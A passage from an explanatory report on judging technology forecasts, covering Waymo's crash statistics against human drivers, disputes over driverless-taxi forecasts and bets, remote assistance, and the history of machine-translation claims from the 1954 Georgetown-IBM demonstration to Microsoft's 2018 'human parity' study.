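| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The driving distance needed to estimate a failure rate shrinks in proportion as the failure becomes more common. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so estimating their rate equally well takes about a seventieth of the driving.

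*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's method for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for counts from zero to ten. The problem barely affects the figures in the last row, where the 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, but it matters much more for a car that is far safer than human drivers. For a car with an 80% lower death rate, RAND's simpler formula, which leaves out the 80% chance of detection, gives only about 78 million miles. That is too low, since even a perfect record needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives this safer car a good chance of proving that it beats human drivers after about 580 million miles.

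All these figures rest on assumptions that real fleets break. The chance of failure has to stay the same, but developers constantly update the software, so strictly speaking each new version starts again from zero. The roads also have to be comparable. The figure of 1.09 covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so failure-free miles on quiet suburban streets are weaker evidence. The human rate has also changed over time, from 1.73 in 1994.

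Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes to road testing. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that, as a result, nobody might be able to measure safety accurately until large numbers of the cars were on the road. If a forecaster requires proof of a low death rate, developers can therefore reach that threshold only after deployment, however safe their cars are.

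### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, according to Waymo. The total is just short of RAND's 275 million, but Waymo is not close to proving how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, partly because its cars have been in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

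For crashes that cause injuries, it has. The company's published differences and percentages imply roughly the following counts over the 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash in which any airbag went off | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
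| Deaths | About 3, at the 2013 national rate | No separate figure | Too few to tell |

The table shows why common events reveal sooner whether the cars are safer than human drivers. If human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, even a record of none could easily be luck. The drop from 1,024 expected injury crashes to 183 could not plausibly be luck. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, but the difference between Waymo's three and the 58 expected of human drivers is large enough to support the same conclusion. Allowing for chance, Waymo's long-run average for that distance could be nearly eight, still far below 58.

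It is harder to judge how well the injury figures predict deaths. Injuries and deaths usually have causes in common, and Waymo argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and phone use. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are real evidence, but they come from crashes that humans caused. Only more miles can rule out a rare fault in the software itself, such as failing to recognize an unusual obstacle at speed, that would add few injuries to the total but many deaths.

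Waymo's record also does not fully meet either of RAND's assumptions. It combines miles from every software version since the service began, because separating them would leave too few for each version. The newest versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown quickly. If the software has steadily improved, the combined figures understate how safe it is today, but a fault introduced last month would barely affect them.

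To make the roads comparable, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. The cars can also request advice from a remote worker. The record therefore supports a claim about driverless taxis on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, which is much narrower than the claim that AI can drive.

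### Disputes over the comparison

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires judgement because the two groups report crashes differently. Until a rule change in 2025, companies like Waymo had to report even a light scrape, and according to IIHS they are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes between ordinary drivers are never reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to allow for this. A critic could challenge that adjustment because the unreported share varies from city to city and is unknown for these five. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes falls only from 82% to about 74%.

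The choice of unit can distort the comparison even more. In the United States in 2022, for every million miles driven, there were about 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

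The measured safety benefit also depends on how often human drivers crash in the same city. In Waymo's figures, its cars have similar rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix, a gap that comes mostly from the difference in human rates.

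Waymo's employees do these calculations, although they have published the method in journal papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the data, but Hawkins reported in The Verge in 2026 that some safety advocates considered it incomplete.

The best outside check is the July 2026 study from IIHS. Its researchers took crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. That left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. The researchers estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of these to the police, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, and were 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.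 For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures cover all crashes that people would normally report, so they are consistent with Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. How much safer Waymo appears than human drivers in the same city therefore depends on which crashes a forecaster counts.

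The human side of the comparison includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo argues that this is the right baseline for measuring the effect of its cars on real streets. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful friend needs a different comparison, but Waymo says there isn't enough mileage data on sober, careful drivers to make one. It can answer a related objection, that its record is better simply because its cars are newer. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

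IIHS directed its sharpest criticism at the federal reporting system. The government requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. The researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Waymo's former rival Cruise and ten for Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. David Harkey, the institute's president, called the results evidence of safety "on a limited scale" and said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

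## Driverless taxis: one service, opposite verdicts

People in Phoenix have been able to hail a Waymo taxi with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020, and by late 2026 the service had spread to more than a dozen other American cities. Forecasters who agree about how these taxis work still disagree about whether they fulfil a forecast of "driverless taxis". Some object that people help the cars remotely. Others object that the cars stay inside set zones or that a new service carries only invited passengers.

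### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Waymo operated in five metropolitan areas: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Quartz (2026) listed 11 in July, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) listed 14 on 1 September. Las Vegas opened two weeks later (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Waymo had planned to start a commercial service in London in September, but in late August it had none of the three official approvals it needed.

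The best ridership figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. Nationwide, Waymo had reached 500,000 paid rides a week by March, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

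Passengers can travel only within a zone that is usually smaller than the city. Waymo keeps enlarging these zones. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that the October expansion covered five areas. Waymo also took its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its cars could handle, but the company was still working on driving in snow. It has since opened in Denver, where snow is common.

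Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in about a dozen cars. Each had an employee in the front passenger seat to step in if something went wrong, and these safety monitors were still riding with paying customers that December. In August 2026 Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. In early November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides with no monitor in the car, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*. Later that month Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, listed eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla offered rides. Some of the cars in Austin and Dallas are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still have drivers because of California's rules.

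Tesla's mileage is harder to interpret than its list of cities. In early September, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this total includes supervised driving. If it does, a forecaster can't use it to judge how far the cars have driven unsupervised.

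### How people help the cars

A Waymo with nobody on board may still get help from people. When the software cannot determine what to do, it sends a request to a control centre, where a worker looks at the car's camera images and sends back an answer or an instruction. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives two examples of what the worker might tell the car, which are to ignore a traffic light that has lost power and to turn left when it has been trying to turn right. This is remote assistance, in which the software still does the steering and braking, whereas in remote driving a person would control the car from a distance. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to go to a stuck car and, for example, close a door that a passenger left open.

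On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then started updating the software to give the cars information about outages and make them act more decisively.

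On ordinary days the cars need much less help. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is about one every 200 miles. In January Brooks had written that the companies' cars were believed to need help "every few miles". He may have been repeating an exaggeration, or workers may answer most requests without the car stopping.

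The same data give about four stops for every 100 rides. But Waymo's cars were empty for nearly half their miles, so if the stops were spread evenly over all miles, about two rides in 100 included one.

These averages are a poor guide to how much help the cars need in a power cut. Over the quarter, California's Waymos made about 73 stops an hour. If each stop took a worker two minutes, two or three people could have handled all the stops in an average hour. In the December power cut, hundreds of cars may have needed the same kind of help within a short time. So a company could report a very low rate of assistance and still have its service fail across a whole city on its worst day.

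### Brooks's taxi forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, so the forecast fails if it happens sooner. Five concern driverless taxis in the United States.

| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | No earlier than | His later comment |
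|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points | 2021 | 2024: San Francisco's did not count, because people were helping the cars |
| Services in 10 major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | 2025: unlikely before 2050 |
| "Such" a service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 2026: correct, even if remote help is allowed |
| A service in one major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, "even in a restricted geographical area" | 2032 | 2025: Waymo's looks like one, but people help the cars |
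| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | None so far |

Brooks expected driverless taxis with fixed stops to reach 50 cities before any city had door-to-door service. But by January 2025, when Waymo served only three cities, it was already offering something close to door-to-door travel in San Francisco. Brooks wrote that it "looks and feels like" the service he had forecast for eight years later, but he refused to count it.

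He had several reasons. He says that when companies promised self-driving taxis in 2018, everyone understood that the cars would need no further human input. Remote workers also cost money, and saving the cost of a driver was a large part of the case for these taxis. In his view, how often people have to intervene will decide whether the business makes a profit. He also uses Waymo regularly and says it chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off right at his house.

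He is equally strict about other people's forecasts. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars up to 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he marks all of them as missed.

In mid-2026 Brooks judged the 50-city forecast by a looser test. He wrote that in 2018 he had meant "really driverless", but that the world had "changed out from under me", so he would also accept services in which a remote worker can intervene. He still excluded cars with a safety driver in either front seat. Even by this test, he said, 50 cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he marked the forecast as correct 18 months early.

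One objection is that Brooks changes the test to suit himself. He excludes Waymo from the 2032 forecast because it uses remote help, but counts it in the 50-city forecast despite that help. Counting Waymo would make him wrong on the first forecast, while he is still right on the second with Waymo included. He left the 2032 forecast open in the same article.

The change does not affect the verdict on the 50-city forecast. Brooks predicted that something would not happen, so counting services with remote help made it easier to prove him wrong. Leaving those services out could only lower the number of cities. He had made the same point in January 2025, when he wrote that even a "watered down version" with remote operators would not reach 50 cities in time. The inconsistency matters only for the 2032 forecast, where the choice of test reverses the verdict.

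That forecast doesn't mention remote help. It requires a "driverless" service, and in ordinary English a car without a driver is driverless even if a remote worker occasionally gives it directions. Brooks is probably right about what people expected in 2018, but he did not write that expectation down. He can't appeal to Waymo's limited zones either, because he explicitly allowed a restricted area.

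Brooks's complaint about drop-offs has more support in the text. He required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations, and a note compared this with what Uber and ordinary taxis could do. A taxi that stops round the corner from his house falls short of that. But the alternative he had in mind in 2018 was a marked stop used only for pick-ups and drop-offs, and Waymo's service is much closer to an ordinary taxi. On the most natural reading, the forecast was wrong by about eight years. To defend it, Brooks would need figures on how far from the requested address Waymo's cars usually stop.

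Read literally, the 50-city forecast counts only services whose cars are also driven by people at other times, because "such" a service refers back to the 10-city forecast, which has that condition. Waymo doesn't run its taxis that way, so a literal judge could exclude all its cities. Everyone now ignores the condition, and Brooks sensibly dropped it in 2026.

Brooks was less careful with the numbers. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026, and argued that it could not then grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. Waymo had 15 by mid-September. Tesla adds only Fort Worth, for a total of 16, although counting by city limits would also add places such as San Jose, which lies within Waymo's Bay Area zone. Waymo has already tripled its cities in less than nine months. If the total tripled again by the end of 2027, it would reach 48. Brooks will probably still be right, since many of the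 remaining big cities have heavy snow or reluctant regulators, but he had little reason to settle the question 18 months early.

### Separate dates for a demonstration and a product

Brooks avoided this kind of dispute in some of his robotics forecasts by giving several dates for the same ability. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, he gave earliest dates of 2026 for a "lab demo", 2030 for an "expensive product" and 2035 for an "affordable product". For a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, he gave 2025 for the demonstration and 2028 for deployment.

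Dates like these let someone who sees an impressive video judge the first forecast without arguing about the others. The gaps between the dates are forecasts too. Brooks expected at least four years between a laboratory success and a product for the rich, and another five before most people could buy one, if each stage came at its earliest date. In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated the home robot, which put his product dates "in real danger". He presumably meant that the products would come much later than the years he had named, since a late product wouldn't make a forecast of "no earlier than 2030" wrong.

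The labels still need definitions. Brooks, writing about robots that help elderly people out of bed, describes a "solid demonstration" as one that "works again and again", which is already a modest form of reliability. He dismisses many videos of humanoid robots because the homes in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. A company that made such a video could reasonably reply that "lab demo" implies a controlled setting, and the two sides would disagree again, though only about the first date.

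Brooks could have done the same for taxis. His 2018 forecasts differed in the number of cities and the type of stop, but they all used the word "driverless". If he had given one date for a service with remote assistance and a later one for a service without it, he could have marked the first forecast wrong in 2025 and kept the second open.

### The Polymarket contract on Tesla's launch

On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a share's price in cents is roughly the percentage chance traders give the event. One contract asked whether Tesla would launch its driverless taxi service by the end of June 2025. By 30 June people had bet $7.2 million on it, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025).

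Tesla's taxis had by then been carrying passengers around Austin for just over a week. But hours before the betting market's deadline, shares that would pay out if Tesla launched the service had fallen to about 2 cents, because only people Tesla had invited could ride. The market's terms excluded any programme "restricted to Tesla employees, invite-only testers, closed-beta participants", so Elon Musk would have had to open the service to everyone in Austin to meet them. One account had bought 420,000 of the shares at an average of about 12 cents, for roughly $50,000, and would have lost 86% of that by selling. The day after the launch, the commentator Gordon Johnson had remarked that stock investors were celebrating while bettors had sharply cut the odds that a launch would happen.

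On 27 June one of Tesla's cars drove itself from the factory to a customer about half an hour away. Tesla could fairly call the trip a demonstration, but it didn't count under the contract, which also explicitly excluded "factory self-delivery features".

There is a good argument for excluding invited passengers. Many of Tesla's were fans with large online followings, who had reasons to be forgiving, and a company that chooses its passengers has some of the control it has in a demonstration. A trader who lost money might answer that "launch" normally means the first day of business, and Hetzner grants that Musk had kept to his timetable "in a basic sense". But the trader could have read the terms before buying, and under them the case was clear.

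Applying the same rule to Waymo would change several launch dates. In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced that the company was welcoming its "first public riders" in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, but Waymo had picked these riders from people who had downloaded its app. Dallas opened to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so the city's launch date would become six months later.

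The count of 14 cities on 1 September would also shrink, to ten at most. Denver, San Diego and Tampa were only starting to admit riders that day, and San Antonio opened to everyone on 14 October, according to that day's entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The rule can also be too strict, as in Dallas, where nearly 150,000 people rode before August. It would be odd to call them all testers. If the Polymarket contract had instead required a minimum number of passengers from outside the company, it would have excluded Tesla's first week but not Dallas.

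The exclusions that Hetzner quotes do not mention the safety monitors. Brooks rejected Tesla's early service because an employee sat in the front of each car, and the Polymarket traders rejected it because the public could not use it. Tesla could have resolved either objection without resolving the other.

### The SAE levels and a bet on level 5

On SAE International's scale of driving automation, nobody has to take over from a level 4 car as long as it stays within its operating conditions, which may include a mapped area and tolerable weather. Level 5 has no such conditions. The levels don't measure how well a car drives or how many people use the system. A shuttle that circles one car park with nobody on standby is at level 4, while the Tesla that crossed the United States in January 2026 without a deliberate intervention was at level 2, because its driver had to keep watching the road.

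Most people would put Waymo at level 4, but Brooks calls it "somewhat less than that", because level 4 means that nobody will need to take over and Waymo's cars sometimes request help. Whether he is right depends on what "take over" means. Waymo's remote workers choose a direction or confirm that a junction is safe, but the software keeps driving, so they don't take over as the standby driver in a level 3 car would. On the night of the power cut, however, some cars couldn't continue until a remote worker answered, and Brooks can fairly say that those cars were not operating without human help.

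John Carmack, a programmer who co-created the video game Doom, has a bet with Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, that avoids this question by setting a stricter standard. Carmack says that level 5 cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030, and Atwood says they won't. The loser gives $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the car must do all the driving "under all conditions", except in natural disasters or emergencies. The passenger gets in and selects a destination, and the journey then requires no human attention. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

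Waymo already serves six of those ten cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. By the end of 2029 it could serve all ten and carry ten times as many people as today, and Carmack would still lose if its cars were limited to set zones or stopped running in heavy snow, because a car with those limits is at level 4. A much smaller company could win the bet for him by selling rides only in Houston, provided its cars could drive just as well anywhere else.

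The terms leave room for argument. "Zero human attention or interaction" may apply only to the passenger, which would allow remote assistance, or to everyone. The exception for emergencies might cover a citywide power cut, and a severe blizzard could count as a natural disaster. It would also be hard to prove that a car can drive in all conditions, so Carmack and Atwood would probably look for places and weather in which the company refuses to operate, and one clear refusal would be enough for Atwood.

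By late 2026, different companies' cars had met different parts of the requirement. Waymo carries passengers with no driver, but only inside its zones. Tesla sells software that can drive across the continent, but customers have to supervise it. Carmack needs one car that can drive that widely without a driver, and he has about three years left. Atwood looks likely to win, mainly because of the limits on where and in what weather the cars can drive. Remote assistance is already rare enough that engineers could plausibly eliminate it from most journeys by the deadline.

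The table below judges each forecast as of early December 2026, assuming that only the condition in the column heading is in dispute. The entries on remote help since 2025 are based on Waymo's cars, because California publishes figures for them. A car with a safety monitor inside also fails the remote-help test.

| Forecast | A ride with no one at the wheel | Public access | No remote help | No limits on place or weather |
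|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Wrong | Wrong | Right so far | Right so far |
| Brooks: no taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028 | Right so far, with about 16 cities | Right so far, with fewer cities | Right so far | Right so far |
| Polymarket: Tesla launches by the end of June 2025 | Right, as the monitor sat in the passenger seat | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
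| Carmack, against Atwood: level 5 by 2030 | Already right | Already right | Not yet met | Not yet met |

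## Machine translation: the 1954 demonstration and the claims of human parity

A reader who knows no Russian can't tell whether an English translation of a Russian text is right, whereas anyone on a pavement in Phoenix can see that a Waymo has no driver. The verdict on a forecast that machines will translate as well as people therefore depends on who checks the output, what they compare it with and how much of the text they see. Researchers have argued about this since the first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954.

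### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. The New York Times reported it on the front page the next day. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately. Most of the sentences were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes."

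The program used the rules to choose between translations and change the order of words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. Its dictionary entry listed "coal" first and "angle" second, with a code that made the program check the next entry. If that entry was the ending *-a*, its code meant "take the second translation", and the program printed "angle". With the ending *-ya*, it printed "coal".

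This worked because Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, had kept the problem small. He gave each Russian entry at most two English translations, and the rules depended only on neighbouring words. There were no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins concludes that the chemistry rules had some generality, since a bigger dictionary would have let the system handle more sentences of the same patterns. But Garvin had designed entries and codes specially for the 20 or so sentences on other subjects, which were the ones the journalists liked best. The computer did produce the translations by following its program, so the event was not a fraud, but the developers had chosen the sentences and then fitted the system to them.

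Even the number of sentences is uncertain. IBM's press release mentioned "more than sixty", but Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found only 12 in all the reports from the time and suspects the organizers may have cut the event short.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times as many rules, so he was assuming that most new words would need no new rules.

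Dostert acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. The comparison was too generous. A demonstration is good evidence for a forecast only if its method can be developed further. Later aircraft kept the Wrights' basic method of control, but after receiving a large grant in 1956, the Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

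### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Dostert's five years ended in January 1959. By then Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had appointed in 1951 as the field's first researcher, had toured nearly all the major American projects. Early progress had convinced many people working on them that a usable system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called this an illusion, because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the simplest ones.

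In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example of a sentence that is hard for a machine to translate. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers understand at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

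Bar-Hillel used the example against a suggestion by Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver thought that a word's meaning would become clear from enough of the words around it. But the sizes of pens aren't in the story about John, so a program could search the whole text without finding them. When colleagues proposed giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even that might not be enough, because people infer facts as well as storing them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs can infer that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and endless other facts of this kind. He knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences as people do.

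Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misled people. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions if many of its words have several translations. Suppose a program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three options each. Only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain, so more than 99% of the work seems done. But the available rules could not settle the last four words, and he expected them to take many times more effort than the other 16 combined. In the 1954 demonstration, Garvin could avoid such words by choosing the sentences.

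Bar-Hillel was right that the early successes did not show high-quality translation to be near. But he also wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example, and Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. That was also a forecast, and it has held up poorly. Machines did lack the necessary knowledge, as he said, but current language models have absorbed much of it from enormous amounts of text and easily recognize that "pen" means a playpen. His sentence is famous enough to be in their training data, so it is no longer a fair test, but they also handle newly invented sentences of the same kind.

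### The ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Three agencies asked for advice from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text from machine-readable text by algorithm, with no human translation or editing. By that standard, the committee wrote, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", and none was in immediate prospect.

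Some of the evidence came from Georgetown, where researchers tried in 1962, after eight years of work, to produce useful translations and had to bring in human editors. The edited translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary ones and cost more.

The committee also reported a 1965 study in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: an ordinary human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and that output after editing. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human translation.

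| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are smaller than the output makes them look. In a passage about animals used in space experiments, one system translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets". A physicist who only wanted to know whether a paper was relevant could probably have managed with such text.

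Cost was a bigger problem for the Air Force. Its machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including editing, while outside contractors charged $33. A government translation service charged only $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts thought its work was better. The average document took the Air Force 109 days. So machine translation was already in regular use in the 1960s, although it was worse and more expensive than human translation.

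ALPAC printed 11 of the 1954 sentences after samples from four systems of the 1960s, and noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable. It called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid, because the 1954 system was a "showcase" built for a handful of sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever their users sent. He is right that the comparison doesn't show a decade of decline, but it does show that the polished sentences of 1954 were a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

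Victor Yngve of MIT made the best forecast in the ALPAC report, partly because he gave no date. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said that the field lacked basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon it would arrive.

### Microsoft's definition of parity

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached "human parity". In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) compared the system with professional translators, a harder standard than the untrained bilingual in the 2016 expert survey. They stated in advance how they would judge parity. A machine achieves it if there is no statistically significant difference between the ratings people give its translations of a test set and the ratings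 they give the human translations.

The test set was a standard set of 2,001 sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual meeting where researchers compare systems. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Three people scored each sentence, and the team mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. The team collected at least 25,200 scores over six rounds and combined three of those rounds for its main result.

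| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| The test set's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft Translator, the public product | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the first two rows was not significant, so the system met the definition. It also beat the test set's original human translation by a clear margin. Whether a machine translates as well as people therefore depends on which translators it is compared with, and Hassan and colleagues complained that test sets often contain poor human translations.

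The public product scored 13 points lower than the research system, which combined the output of nine models. Microsoft had reached its milestone on a benchmark, with software its customers did not have. Hassan and colleagues also cautioned that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

This definition is risky to borrow for a forecast because a test can fail to find a difference either when there is none or when the test is too small. Suppose that raters choose between two translations and prefer the human one 55% of the time. That split is not significant with 100 judgements, so the machine counts as having reached parity, but it becomes significant with about 385, and the same machine fails. Microsoft collected far more ratings than that, so it did not reach parity by keeping its test small, but a less scrupulous developer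 could. A safer definition would name the largest gap that still counts as equal, such as one point in 100, and require enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

### Whole articles instead of sentences

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and by August two teams had re-examined them. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that the raters had missed errors because they saw each sentence alone. They hired professional translators, averaging nearly 14 years of experience, and used only articles originally written in Chinese. Four of the translators saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. Both groups judged single sentences as well as whole articles, and could declare a tie.

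| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | No |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | Yes |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | Yes |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | Yes |

In the first row, translators better qualified than Microsoft's raters reproduced its result and, if anything, favoured the machine translation. When the translators answered the same question after seeing whole articles, they preferred the human translation.

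One six-sentence article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" each time. Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of the translated sentences may find nothing badly wrong with it, but someone reading the whole article would think it described three products. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent.

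In the third row, translators who judged only the English preferred the human version even on single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, and asking about the English instead would have been enough to change the verdict.

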